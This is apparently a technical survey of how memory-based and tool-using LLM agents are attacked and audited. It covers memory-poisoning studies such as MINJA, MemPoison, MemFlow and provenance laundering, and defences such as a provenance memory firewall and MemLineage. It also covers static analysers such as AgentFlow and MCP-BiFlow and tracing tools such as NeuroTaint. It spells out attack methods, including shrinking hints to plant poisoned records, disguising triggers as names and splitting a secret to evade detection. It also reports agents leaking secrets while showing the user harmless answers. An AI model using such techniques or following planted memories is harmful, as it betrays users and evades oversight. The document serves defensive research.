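*When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, by d'Oleire Uquillas, describes Princeton experiments in which one user planted a message that changed what an agent did for another user, because the agent shared one memory across users and platforms. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco warns that a corrupted memory can also reach subagents working in the background. He recommends giving memories expiry dates and tracking their origins, as companies already do with passwords and keys.

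Sharing memory between customers also makes the audit harder. If the claim entered through one customer's conversation and influenced another's, an investigator needs both customers' logs but may not have the right to read the first customer's.

### MINJA and its conditions

The best-known experiment on shared memory is MINJA, from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025). Its attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions and read the answers, whereas earlier attacks required direct write access to the memory store.

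One attack targets agents that save past questions with their own reasoning and use them as examples for similar questions later. The attacker asks a question with an added hint that leads the agent into a wrong reasoning step. The attacker then repeats the question with shorter and shorter hints, until the agent saves a normal-looking question with the wrong reasoning attached. When another user asks something similar, the agent retrieves that record and may copy its reasoning. In a hospital's records system, for example, the agent could look up the wrong patient.

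According to TechRadar, the MINJA attack planted its records in over 95% of attempts and changed the later answer in over 70%, but under idealised conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested the attack on agents that answer questions about health records and found it much less effective when their memory already held legitimate entries.

Retrieval explains at least part of the drop, since it returns only a few records. Suppose it returns four, and one poisoned record ties with 39 good ones for relevance. If retrieval breaks ties at random, the poisoned record has a 4 in 40 chance of reaching the model. If the store held only three other relevant records, the poisoned one would always reach the model. An attacker can improve those odds by planting more records or by matching the expected question more closely, so a full store makes the attack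 harder but doesn't prevent it.

Another paper titled *MemPoison* (2026) criticizes earlier attack studies for assuming that the agent would store text as it arrived. Real systems extract and rewrite the text first, which can remove the words an attack depends on. The paper presents an attack designed to survive rewriting by disguising its trigger as a name, because models tend to copy names exactly when they paraphrase.

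### Memories that change which tools run

*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stored memory can change an agent's choice of tools. Its framework, MemFlow, first has the agent save a rule through a normal conversation. It then clears the conversation history, so that the agent's behaviour depends only on the task, the retrieved memory and the model. Finally, it gives the agent harmless tasks and compares its tool calls with a policy that lists forbidden tools and required call orders.

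The experiments used GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025, with tools from the frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex. A planted memory made the agent use a forbidden tool in 91.7–100% of trials and changed the order of steps in 52.8–69.4%. The agent also made the forbidden choices on unrelated kinds of task in at least 97.2% of trials, and kept making them throughout every long run.

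A change in the order of tool calls, which combines control influence with delayed reuse, is harder to catch because each call may be permitted. If an agent makes a transfer before running the check that should have come first, comparing its calls against a list of allowed tools won't reveal the error.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues also tried separating system rules from user preferences and giving the rules priority. In more than half of the scenarios, the agent still deviated over 85% of the time.

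These rates show how strongly memory steers an agent once a rule is stored. They are weaker evidence of how easily a stranger could store one, because the experiment wrote the rule into memory through the agent's user-facing channel. The proof that memory caused the deviations also assumes that the model would otherwise have obeyed the policy. An auditor using this method should also run the same tasks with a clean memory and subtract any deviations that occur there.

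### Attacks that take time to appear

To study when an attack becomes visible, researchers at the Universities of Regina and Calgary examined 2,614 simulated attacks, each over many steps, as one of them explains in an article carried by Stuff. The four types were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, slow drift, and backdoors that wait for a trigger. Slow drift and backdoors could pass checks of each step until their effects appeared in later interactions.

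In some attacks, the agent's behaviour became more worrying, then less so, before the attack succeeded. A tester who saw the improvement might reasonably have stopped testing, so the researchers recommend judging a whole sequence of interactions. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that a monitor can detect much of the risk from the retrieved memories, before the model writes anything.

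The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026) that the study appeared in IEEE Access, and notes that simulated attacks can't show how common real ones are. The article also mentions a demonstration by the security team Unit 42, in which outside text altered an Amazon Bedrock agent's session summaries and so carried instructions into later sessions.

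### Lost origin without a successful attack

Most of these experiments count an attack only if the agent eventually does something wrong. Xu, Xiao and colleagues also measured a *laundering rate*, the share of cases in which the memory presents outside text as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. Their *attack success rate* is the share in which the agent later carries out a high-risk action that the user hasn't authorised.

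The experiment used 96 malicious cases adapted from AgentDojo, with banking, travel, Slack and office tools. In each case, a model turned outside text into a memory, and the agent then used that memory in a separate task. The model was told to write helpful memories but was given no instruction to track sources. The rows of this table differ only in which model wrote the memories.

| Model that wrote the memory | Laundered memories | Successful attacks |
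|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92 of 96 (0.958) | 5 of 96 (0.052) |
| Mistral-7B | 93 of 96 (0.969) | 5 of 96 (0.052) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 95 of 96 (0.990) | 8 of 96 (0.083) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96 of 96 (1.000) | 10 of 96 (0.104) |
| Llama3-8B | 96 of 96 (1.000) | 12 of 96 (0.125) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 of 96 (1.000) | 47 of 96 (0.490) |

With Qwen2.5-3B, at least 87 laundered memories did not lead to a successful attack. For an attack to succeed, the memory must keep enough detail to act on, retrieval must return it, and the model must follow it. The memory "User reorders filters from the usual shop" falsely describes the user's habits, but it doesn't name a shop, so an agent can't use it to place the attacker's order.

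When the harness stored the outside text unchanged, all 96 attacks succeeded, even though the text still showed where it came from.

A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a store is safe. Replacing the 3B writer with the 14B one raised successful attacks from 8 to 47, while laundering hardly changed because it was already almost complete. These are small models from 2024 and earlier, and a writer told to record sources would probably do better. But a memory that misattributes a claim stays in the store and could still affect how the agent handles a different request.

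Reading the finished memories doesn't solve the problem. A filter for typical injection phrases stopped none of the attacks on memories from the 14B model, because the rewriting had removed those phrases. In a separate test on cases derived from recorded AgentDojo runs, Xu, Xiao and colleagues also tried inferring each memory's source from its wording. A strict version blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive one let through 98.4% of the attacks.

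### A purchase at the memory firewall

Their remedy, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, keeps the source outside the text. The model writes the content of a memory, but the platform fills in separate fields for its source, level of trust and history. The model can't edit those fields, so writing "the user confirmed this" in the content has no effect. The levels of trust are

unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user confirmed < system.

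A trusted tool's output doesn't automatically get the "trusted tool" level. If the tool has read a web page, its output counts as external.

The central rule is that a claim q has no more authority than the least trusted source supporting it:

authority(q) ≤ min { authority(o) : o supports q }.

This is the integrity version of Denning's join, applied to each claim instead of the whole context. The filter size can therefore keep a higher level than the shop's name, even if both are in the same memory. Only a recorded declassification can raise a claim's level, and it must specify the same user, target and kind of action.

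When the model proposes a tool call, ordinary code compares the authority behind the call with the risk of the action. Reading requires at least external authority, and opening a saved workflow requires user history. Purchases, password changes and actions with outside effects, such as sending email, require user confirmation.

The filter order goes through the gate as follows:

1. The model proposes to buy size 2 filters from Filterbarn. The tool's definition marks the call as a purchase, so it needs "user confirmed".
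2. The gate matches the arguments to stored memories. The size is in a memory of something the owner typed, assuming she gave it herself, so it has "user history". The shop comes from the web page, so it has "external".
3. The lower of the two is "external", which is below "user confirmed". The gate refuses the purchase and can ask the owner to confirm it.
4. If she agrees, the platform records her confirmation for this shop and this kind of action. The gate checks the call again and allows it.

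The assistant could still use the memory to look up Filterbarn's prices without asking the owner. Even if the shop's name had come from one of her earlier messages, the purchase would have needed confirmation, because "user history" isn't enough to authorise spending. If she had named the shop in her current request, that request would have authorised the order.

With correct labels, no unauthorised high-risk action passed the gate in any of the tests, including 629 malicious cases derived from AgentDojo runs. That is less surprising than it sounds. An attack counted as successful only if outside text alone caused such an action, and the gate is a fixed rule against exactly that. The tests with faulty labels are more informative:

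| Fault introduced | Attacks that passed | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of sources missing | 0% | 89% |
| 20% of sources missing | 0% | 81% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 9% | 100% |
| 10% of actions marked as merely reading | 11% | 100% |

Missing labels make the agent less useful because the gate treats unknown sources as untrusted. False labels let attacks through at roughly the rate of mislabeling.

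The firewall can also refuse a legitimate action when retrieval misses the memory holding the user's confirmation. With 20 distracting memories in the store and ten returned per request, that memory was sometimes missing, and the agent completed only 79% of legitimate actions. Returning 20 raised this to 99%. The firewall added about 0.15 milliseconds in a small test with LangGraph, so the extra questions to the user are probably a greater burden than the delay. Xu, Xiao and colleagues didn't measure whether people who see many such questions begin to approve them without reading.

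One comparison makes the system look better than it is. With memories from the 14B model, the agent completed one of 24 legitimate AgentDojo tasks without a defence and all 24 with the firewall. A gate can only refuse actions, so the improvement must come from something else, probably the more structured memories.

Argument matching can also miss control influence, where a memory affects whether or when the agent acts. Suppose the owner once confirmed a payment to her landlord, and a web page later adds the memory "rent is due a week early this month". The proposed payment matches the confirmed memory. The false memory contains no account number, so the gate does not include it in the check, and the payment can go through. A confirmation limited to one date and amount would prevent this, but the experiments used a simple yes or no. The evaluation also leaves out memory stores shared between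 customers and harm that builds up from several low-risk actions.

### Signed entries with a family tree

An agent also writes new memories from old ones. After a few months, a memory such as "User prefers Filterbarn for household supplies" might derive from the filter note, with the web page several steps back. MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records those steps.

In MemLineage, each entry carries a digital signature from its writer, and an append-only log reveals later changes. The signature on the sentence about household supplies proves that the agent wrote it but doesn't show what influenced it. MemLineage therefore also lists the earlier entries that influenced each new one, with a weight for each link. If a chain leads back to external material and every link in it has a weight above a threshold, MemLineage marks the new entry as untrusted. The agent can still read the entry, but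 a gate blocks sensitive actions that depend on it.

The weights come from methods like those for measuring what a model call used, such as attention or a second model's judgement. Their errors matter more over a long chain. Ouyang and Hou consider a case in which the first link has weight 0.9 and each later one is 0.7 times the one before. The weight of link K is then

0.9 × 0.7ᴷ⁻¹,

which is 0.31 for the fourth link and 0.22 for the fifth. A threshold of 0.30 catches a chain of four links but loses the fifth, and with it the connection to the web page. They recommend at most 0.10 for chains of five. A lower threshold also marks more harmless memories as untrusted because of some slight connection to a web page, which brings back label creep.

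In a scripted test that called no real model, MemLineage stopped all three types of attack, while signatures alone stopped one. In a second test, on six banking cases with a Codex-based agent, only one of the six attacks succeeded without a defence, so Ouyang and Hou deliberately made the agent vulnerable. All six attacks then succeeded without MemLineage and none with it. Having no failures in six cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 39%.

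MemLineage can sometimes repair a call instead of refusing it, by replacing an untrusted argument with an authorised value from a trusted source. If the owner had approved another shop for filters, MemLineage could redirect the order to that shop.

### Labels that are wrong from the start

Both systems depend on the platform labeling text correctly when it arrives. MemLineage's signatures protect all labels from later tampering, including wrong ones. A platform that assigns labels by channel would record the user as the source of the text behind the "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found. A harness could create the same error inside the system by passing a delegated task to a subagent as a user message.

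Scoring each memory's trustworthiness does not rely on the channel, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* found that score thresholds were hard to set. Strict thresholds rejected every memory, including the useful ones, and loose thresholds missed subtle attacks.

Someone who later discovers a bad label has to clean up the store. *MemSecBench* (2026) tests whether a system can remove a harmful memory while keeping every required benign one, starting from the same stored state that it uses to test the attack. This selective removal is difficult when the agent has merged the harmful claim into other notes. If the owner deletes only the original filter note, the later sentence about household supplies remains. Deleting everything written since that day would also remove the plumber's hours and the son's nut allergy. If the system had recorded the sources of each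 entry, the owner could list the entries derived from the web page and review only those, provided no links were missing.

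## What can static analysis recover from an agent's source code?

Logs and memory labels exist only once an agent has run. Before then, an auditor can use static analysis to list the routes that the agent's source code allows information to take. Conventional analysers miss most of these routes because they don't account for what a framework does with a list of tools or a session object. Wang and colleagues built an analyser, AgentFlow, that accounts for this behaviour.

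### From source code to a graph

AgentFlow first looks for framework constructs, such as the decorator that registers a tool, the call that creates an agent or the argument that attaches a session. Frameworks express the same idea differently, so Wang and colleagues wrote rules that translate 143 constructs from five frameworks into a common vocabulary. For example, the OpenAI Agents SDK passes control to another agent through a handoff, while LangGraph has a command that names the next step and also updates shared state.

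The second step is to resolve aliases, which means working out which object each name refers to. A tool list may contain only the name `send_email`, which the developer defined elsewhere. AgentFlow traces the name to its definition and finds the remote tool and its approval setting. If one file calls a memory store `session` and another calls it `history`, the analyser has to establish that both names refer to the same object. Otherwise the graph will contain two private stores instead of one shared store.

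AgentFlow then writes its findings as short facts. For the two-agent program discussed earlier, they include `Transfer(ResearchAgent, OpsAgent)` for the handoff and `WriteState(ResearchAgent, ResearchMem)` for the session. From these facts it builds three graphs with the same nodes, which are agents, prompts, models, tools, memory stores and control policies such as approvals. The component graph connects each agent to its parts. The control-flow graph connects an agent to the tools it may call and the agents it may hand over to, with any approval in between. The data-flow graph has six kinds of edge:

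| Edge | What it carries |
|---|---|
| Prompt → agent | Instructions that enter the context |
| Agent → tool | The arguments of a call |
| Tool → agent | The result of a call |
| Agent → agent | A message, task result or handoff |
| Agent → memory | A write |
| Memory → agent | A read |

One entry in a tool list creates both an argument edge and a result edge, even though the program never calls the tool directly. Each agent is a single node, so anything that enters it may leave by any outgoing edge. This applies the conservative merging described earlier to everything an agent does, rather than to one model call.

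### A query across shared memory

An auditor can now ask questions of the graph. The main query that Wang and colleagues tested looks for prompts that can influence a sensitive tool. It returns every combination of a prompt p, an agent a and a sensitive tool c for which

1. p ⇝ a in the data-flow graph,
2. a ⇝ c in the control-flow graph, and
3. a → c is an argument edge.

The arrow ⇝ means that one or more edges lead from the first node to the second.

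Suppose a developer splits the household assistant in two. An inbox agent reads email and saves notes, and a payments agent reads the notes and pays bills. Neither hands over to the other. Call their prompts p₁ and p₂. The data-flow graph contains these routes:

p₁ → inbox agent → notes → payments agent → pay

read_mail → inbox agent

p₂ → payments agent

The first condition holds for p₁ with both agents, since p₁ reaches the payments agent through the notes. It holds for p₂ only with the payments agent. The second and third conditions leave only the payments agent, because the inbox agent can't call the payment tool. The query therefore returns two results:

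(p₁, payments agent, pay) and (p₂, payments agent, pay).

The first result is more useful because the query connects the two agents even if they are in different files and never exchange a message. If the developer removes the notes, the first result disappears and the second remains.

The query starts only from prompts. A stranger's email enters through `read_mail`, and the query finds the rest of its route only because the inbox agent's prompt follows the same route. Reported paths can pass through memory but can't start there. If a separate program writes the notes, its prompts aren't in the graph, so the query returns only the result for p₂, which doesn't show that the notes matter. The graph already has the edges needed for a broader query that also starts from memory stores and from the results of tools that read outside material.

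Under this definition, an approval is just another node on the control-flow path, so the query reports a tool even if a person must approve every call. A tool that takes no arguments can't meet the third condition, although an email could still influence whether the agent calls it.

The query also does not consider whose data is in a shared store. In *Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps*, Sen and Liu (2026) propose a static analysis for this problem that looks for places where different users' data overlap. They treat the model as a black box and plan to refine the results by testing the running program.

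### What AgentFlow found in 5,399 projects

Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with two other analysers for agent code, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar, on 60 projects. AgentFlow recovered a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per project, while the other two recovered medians of at most four nodes and two edges. Only AgentFlow recovered any data-flow edges. These counts do not measure how many of the recovered nodes and edges are correct.

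The prompt-to-tool query, run on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, returned 4,357 findings in 238 of them (4.4%). In 129 of those 238 projects the sensitive tool could send data outside, in 74 it could access files, in 42 it could query a database, and in 41 it could run commands or code. Some projects fall into more than one group.

The rates differ greatly between frameworks:

| Framework | Projects | Data-flow constructs with rules | Projects with findings |
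|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain/LangGraph | 3,823 | 3 | 133 (3.5%) |
| CrewAI | 947 | 4 | 10 (1.1%) |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 442 | 12 | 63 (14.3%) |
| LlamaIndex | 146 | 7 | 27 (18.5%) |
| Semantic Kernel | 41 | 6 | 5 (12.2%) |

The two frameworks with the fewest data-flow rules also have the lowest rates. An analyser can't report a path whose edges it doesn't recognise, so these low rates may reflect missed paths, though the projects may also be safer or the frameworks may need fewer rules. LangChain and LangGraph account for 71% of the projects, so the overall rate of 4.4% depends heavily on how well three rules cover them.

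Two authors checked 100 AgentFlow reports against the source code and confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities. Of the 27 false alarms, 25 still had a valid path, but the tool at the end was less dangerous than AgentFlow had rated it. Thirteen of these tools only read local files, seven ran read-only database queries and five were restricted calculators. For an auditor tracing where information can go, 98 of the 100 reports were therefore right about the path. Some of the 25 could still matter, because a tool that reads any file the model names can bring private text into the context.

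The authors also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. That doesn't mean AgentFlow finds 91% of risks. Recall, the share of real risks that a tool finds, also depends on how many unreported agents there are. Suppose an analyser reports 1,000 agents, 730 of them correctly, and misses a risk in 9% of the rest. If the rest number 1,000, it misses 90 and its recall is

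730 / (730 + 90) ≈ 89%.

If there are 20,000 unreported agents with powerful tools, AgentFlow misses 1,800 and its recall is 29%. Wang and colleagues don't give that number, so nobody can calculate AgentFlow's recall from the audit. The audit also relied on reading code, so a confirmed report means that the code allows a path, not that anyone has observed text taking it at run time.

### Following text inside a tool

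AgentFlow treats each tool as a single node and doesn't trace what happens inside it. Other analysers start closer to the dangerous operation. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues), for example, starts from the model's output, so it doesn't have to determine which inputs the output used. It checks only that the prompt isn't a fixed string.

TaintP2X begins with 97 library functions that return model output and 236 functions that could do harm with it. Developers often wrap library calls in their own functions, so a language model reads the surrounding code and adds those wrappers to the first list. The analyser searches forward from the model's output and backward from the potentially harmful functions, and keeps the paths where the two searches meet. A language model then discards paths on which the program already checks the text properly.

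TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities. It also reported 101 paths in 75 projects when run on 4,772 popular repositories. He et al. sent 40 of these paths to the developers, who had confirmed seven by publication.

Before the language model's final filtering, TaintP2X had 95 real paths and 168 false ones. Afterwards it had 78 and 36. He and colleagues count only four real paths as wrongly discarded, but their total of real paths changes between the two stages, so the loss could be as high as 17. This is probably a good trade for a security team with limited time, but an auditor who needs a complete list of flows might prefer the unfiltered results.

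Static analysis suits programs whose own code acts on the model's answer. For example, the coding tool gpt-engineer let the model choose which files to edit. It added the name of its workspace folder to the front of each file path, but a path could still lead out of the folder. A reviewer could have found that flow by following a variable through the code.

When a framework delivers the model's output to a tool, no variable connects the two. Agent Audit, the scanner from Zhang and colleagues, handles this by recognising 12 ways of declaring a tool and treating the tool's parameters as untrusted. It found 40 of the 42 vulnerabilities in its developers' own benchmark, with six false alarms. But it follows data only within a single function, so it can't trace an argument that a tool passes to a helper function to run as a command.

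Agent Audit also scores its confidence in each finding. A dangerous operation inside a tool starts at 0.90, compared with 0.55 in an ordinary function. If the code appears to sanitise the input, the scanner multiplies the score by 0.20, which gives

0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18.

The scanner hides findings that score below 0.30. It accepts a test of the input's type as sanitisation, but a command can be a string and still be unsafe. With this threshold, a harmless-looking type test could therefore cause the scanner to hide a serious flaw.

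### Three identical commands

Cui, who built the analyser AgentSecGraph, argues that finding a dangerous operation is only the start, and illustrates this with three tools that run the same command. A simplified version is:

```python
def tool_a(cmd):
    run(cmd)

def tool_b(cmd):
    cmd = "date"
    run(cmd)

def tool_c(cmd):
    if cmd in ALLOWED:
        run(cmd)
```

A scanner that searches for `run` gives the same warning for all three tools. AgentSecGraph works backward from each `run` and finds that the model's text reaches the command in `tool_a` and `tool_c`, but not in `tool_b`, where a constant replaces it first. It also records the list in `tool_c` as a possible safeguard, but does not check whether the list is strict enough.

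All three tools still allow control influence. The model's output determines whether `tool_b` runs at all and which allowed command `tool_c` executes. An email in the context could affect either outcome, but AgentSecGraph's dependency evidence covers only data that reaches the operation.

AgentSecGraph recovered such evidence for 41.15% of the 23,866 operations. The rate was 84% for writing files, 65% for reading them and 34% for running commands, but only 11% for calling external tools and 2% for controlling a browser. AgentSecGraph therefore found evidence least often for some of the operations most likely to carry text out of the program. Cui cautions that these differences reflect the analyser and the sample, not how risky each kind of operation is. The analyser follows values only through nearby code and recognised a framework construct for only 3% of the operations.

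Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had safeguards or limits on their use that ruled out a vulnerability under the tested conditions. These cases weren't a random sample, but they show why a path to a powerful operation needs to be examined further before anyone calls it a flaw.

### Code on an MCP server

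An agent's developer may know little more about a remote MCP tool than its name and address. When the server's code is public, an auditor can analyse it separately. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes MCP-BiFlow, which analyses server code for flows in two directions. A request flow carries an argument from the agent to a sensitive operation on the server. A return flow carries outside content or private data into the result the server sends back.

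The analyser first has to find the code that implements each tool. Hou and colleagues found the simplest form of declaration in 54 of 100 Python servers and 30 of 100 JavaScript or TypeScript servers. Many of the others use one handler that receives every call and chooses a function by the tool's name. For example, in a server with a tool called `fetch_html`, one handler lists the tool and another compares the requested name with "fetch_html" before calling code in a different file. MCP-BiFlow collects both pieces and matches them by name, so it can follow this tool's arguments without mixing in those of other tools. When the researchers disabled this step, the number of confirmed findings in their reviewed set fell from 424 to 287.

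MCP-BiFlow detected 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities. MCPScan, another scanner designed for MCP, detected 11. Snyk Code detected 10, Semgrep eight and CodeQL one. CodeQL's default queries don't recognise MCP tools, so its analysis has no starting point. Rules written for agents greatly improved CodeQL's results in the earlier OpenClaw tests, which suggests that much of this gap comes from missing rules. One of the two vulnerabilities MCP-BiFlow missed was in the web-fetching server that its developers use to explain the method. The analyser lost track of the arguments when the code unpacked them into parameters with default values.

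MCP-BiFlow produced 549 groups of candidate paths across 15,452 server repositories. Manual review confirmed 118 paths in 87 servers, and 111 of those paths ended in code execution. One server offered a text editor that could also list a folder's contents. The server inserted the folder's path into a shell command after checking only that the path was absolute, so the path could contain further commands.

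None of the 32 known cases consists only of a return flow, and all 118 confirmed paths end in code execution, a database query or a network request. This is partly because a web-fetching tool is supposed to return web pages, so few people would report that as a vulnerability. Return flows still matter to an agent's owner, because a returned page can bring a stranger's instructions into the context.

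The two kinds of analysis would complement each other. MCP-BiFlow can establish that a tool returns outside content, and AgentFlow's graph has a result edge for every tool. An auditor with both could mark the edges that carry untrusted text and start queries from them.

### What an agent bill of materials adds

A software bill of materials lists the packages in a program, so that its owner can quickly check whether any of them has a newly discovered flaw. Versions for AI add models and datasets. An agent bill of materials also lists agents, prompts, tools and memory stores, and records how they connect.

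AgentFlow generates one by listing everything connected to each agent in the component graph. In the comparison of inventory tools described earlier, it analysed 98 of the 100 projects and recorded 2,295 components and 1,008 links. Of these links, 403 joined an agent to a tool and 36 joined an agent to a memory store.

If a company learns that a mail server has been returning malicious text, it can use these links to look up which agents use the server and which other agents share their memory. The links could also help with code review. Adding `session=session` changes one line of code, but it would add a link between an agent and a store to the next bill of materials, and a team could require someone to approve each new link of that kind.

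A static list can't record what passed along a link. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second layer, which their software fills in while the agent runs. Their Agent-BOM connects each action to the tools and memory it used, and records details such as where a text came from and whether the user confirmed an action.

One test of Agent-BOM used an attack on OpenClaw that crossed two sessions. The attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it as a user preference. In the second session, the agent retrieved the memory and ran the command. An auditor can use the Agent-BOM graph to trace the deletion back to the memory, and then to the message that created it. The memory store belongs to the graph's static layer, so it connects the two sessions even though they share no conversation.

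The evidence consists of four attack scenarios that Li and colleagues staged. They don't report tests on ordinary sessions, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The graph also depends on what the harness records. To capture how OpenClaw assembled its context, they had to add recording code at several points in the program.

### Where the source code runs out

A static graph contains every route that the declarations permit, including routes the model will never take. The largest of AgentFlow's graphs has 17,678 edges, too many to review by hand. Security engineers often accept such over-approximation because extra paths are safer than missing ones. But the graph covers only constructs that the analyser recognises, so it can contain many harmless paths and still lack a dangerous one.

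Custom code is the main cause of the gaps. The nine risks that AgentFlow missed in the audit mostly involved tools that the program attached at runtime, developers' own wrappers around commands or tools, and orchestration that didn't follow a framework's usual pattern. AgentFlow may recognise almost nothing in an agent loop written entirely in plain Python, even if the code is easy for a person to read. Wang and colleagues cover only Python programs and exclude finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, so their results don't show how common such paths are in the products most people use.

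Static analysis is also limited for remote tools. An analysis of a server's public repository applies only to that version of the code, and the company that hosts the server may run a different one. Agent Audit can connect to a running server and check its tool descriptions, which are not in the agent's own repository, for suspicious instructions without calling any of the tools. However, the server's operator can change the descriptions after the check.

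Frameworks change too, and an analyser's rules describe how a framework behaved when the rules were written. If the OpenAI Agents SDK began to pass only the latest message in a handoff, many flows would disappear from programs whose source code had not changed. AgentFlow would keep reporting those flows until someone updated the rule. If a framework began to pass more data instead, AgentFlow would miss the new flows.

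## What can be reconstructed from a record of the agent's run?

Static analysis lists the routes that information could take. A trace, which is the record of a finished run, can rule many of them out. If the household assistant read no web pages on Tuesday and retrieved no memories, no web page influenced the email it sent that day. But a trace can settle such questions only if it contains the relevant information, and someone still has to work out which of the recorded texts influenced which actions.

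### Leaks that the user's conversation doesn't show

The simplest record is the conversation the user saw. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a leak would be visible there. The agent had a secret in its context and a tool for making web requests. When the user asked for a summary of a web page, the harness automatically added the page's text and its hidden description to the context. Planted instructions told the agent to send the secret to an outside server. The server received a request in 423 of 480 runs, and in 95% of those runs the agent's answer to the user looked harmless. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, the server received nothing.

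The 88% leak rate comes from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the secret in plain view and minimal instructions, so it isn't a good estimate for current products. The 95% figure is more relevant to auditing, because a request made through a tool doesn't have to appear in the answer, whichever model is used.

In half the runs, the planted text told the agent to split the secret into four pieces and send them separately. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in only 26% of these runs, compared with 97% when the agent sent the secret whole. The paper reports an even lower rate for the first three requests together, which is impossible under its own definition, so the figures for split secrets may contain an error. Even so, four characters of a key are hard to recognise as sensitive on their own. A record of where they came from would connect them to the key.

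### What common logs contain

Suppose an auditor wants to know why the assistant emailed the gate code to an electrician. The trace should contain the exact context of the model call that produced the email, including the retrieved note. It should also identify the conversation in which the assistant wrote that note and the earlier email that the code came from. To repeat the call, the auditor needs to know which model and tools were in use.

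OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It represents each operation, such as a model call, as a "span" with named fields. The list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* covers much of what an auditor needs, though with gaps:

| What an auditor needs | What the fields can hold |
|---|---|
| Text of each model call | Instructions and messages in the order sent, which the logging software may filter or shorten |
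| Tool calls | Arguments and results |
| Tool descriptions | Tool definitions, without their optional parts by default |
| Retrieved text | The search query, with at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document |
| Links between sessions | An identifier for the conversation |
| Versions | The agent's version and the model that answered, but not a tool's version |

Logging software may also leave out the messages. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* makes recording prompts and outputs optional, so a team can have a detailed log of an incident without any of the text.

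Logging a memory's identifier is a weak substitute for logging the retrieved text, because memories change. If the log records only that retrieval returned note 17, and the assistant has since merged that note with another, the identifier now leads to different text. The original text may still be in the recorded messages, but it may not be labeled as note 17.

The conversation identifier doesn't connect sessions either. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends recording the identifier when it is readily available, but the identifier groups only the messages of one conversation. To link the March conversation about the son's nut allergy with the cake order in June, the harness has to store the March identifier with the memory and log which memory it read in June. Newer conventions make this easier. The documentation of Latitude, a tracing service, lists separate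 operations for creating, updating, deleting and searching memory records. According to TrueFoundry, the conventions as a whole are still marked as under development.

Full logs can become large because each model call normally repeats the previous context. If each of 40 calls adds 1,000 tokens, the calls together contain

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 820,000 tokens,

of which only 40,000 are new. A harness can avoid most of the repetition by storing each message once and recording which messages went into each call.

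Developers can also collect a trace through callbacks, which are functions that a framework runs at set points. NeuroTaint, a tracing tool by Cai and colleagues, uses LangChain's callbacks for the start and end of each tool call, and developers can add it with a few lines of code. But these callbacks don't run when the harness itself adds text to the context, as it did with the web page in *Silent Egress*. They also don't record data that tools exchange through shared state, such as the access token in the earlier example of the news and preferences tools.

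Even a complete trace only lists events. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, distinguishes a trace from provenance, which also records how the events are related.

### One sentence through NeuroTaint

NeuroTaint tries to recover these relations after the run. A policy file lists which tools count as sources and which as sinks. For each call to a sink, the program finds the earlier sources that could have reached it, then looks for evidence that they did.

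Suppose the household assistant reads a long online guide to a kitchen tap. One sentence in the guide says the filter needs replacing every three months. The assistant saves a note, "Kitchen filter: replace quarterly." Two months later, the owner asks it to tell her new lodger how to look after the kitchen, and it emails him, asking him to put in a fresh cartridge four times a year.

NeuroTaint keeps a graph in which each tool call is a node. When the guide arrives, it attaches a taint label that identifies the source. When the assistant saves the note, NeuroTaint stores the label beside it, and at the end of the session it saves the whole graph to disk. Two months later it reloads the graph, and retrieving the note restores the label. This doesn't raise an alert, because the assistant may retrieve a note and never use it. The check begins when the assistant calls the email tool, and has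 up to four stages:

1. NeuroTaint looks for a random marker that it added to the guide when the assistant first read it. A marker in the email would be near-certain evidence of copying, but the assistant left it out of the note.
2. It looks for shared wording, dividing the length of the longest match by the length of the shorter text. If the email has 130 characters and the longest match has 13, the result is 13/130 = 0.10, below the threshold of 0.15.
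3. It compares meanings. A small model turns the guide and the email into lists of numbers, and NeuroTaint measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. The threshold is normally 0.60, but 0.85 for text retrieved from memory. Most of the guide is about plumbing, so suppose the result is only 0.40.
4. It splits the guide into short chunks and compares each one with the email. If the chunk about replacing the filter scores 0.88 and enough of the text matches, NeuroTaint reports a flow from the guide to the email.

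The marker has to be in place before the run, so it can't help with an old log. It is most likely to disappear from the end of a document when a summariser cuts off the end, although Cai and colleagues argue that a marker placed there survives. Pi's compaction, for example, cuts long tool results to 2,000 characters.

The second stage can also match by accident. In a 60-character email, nine shared characters are enough to reach 0.15, and "the filter" has ten. This assumes the match must be an unbroken run, as the paper's examples suggest. But the paper names the longest common subsequence as its measure, which allows gaps and would make accidental matches even easier.

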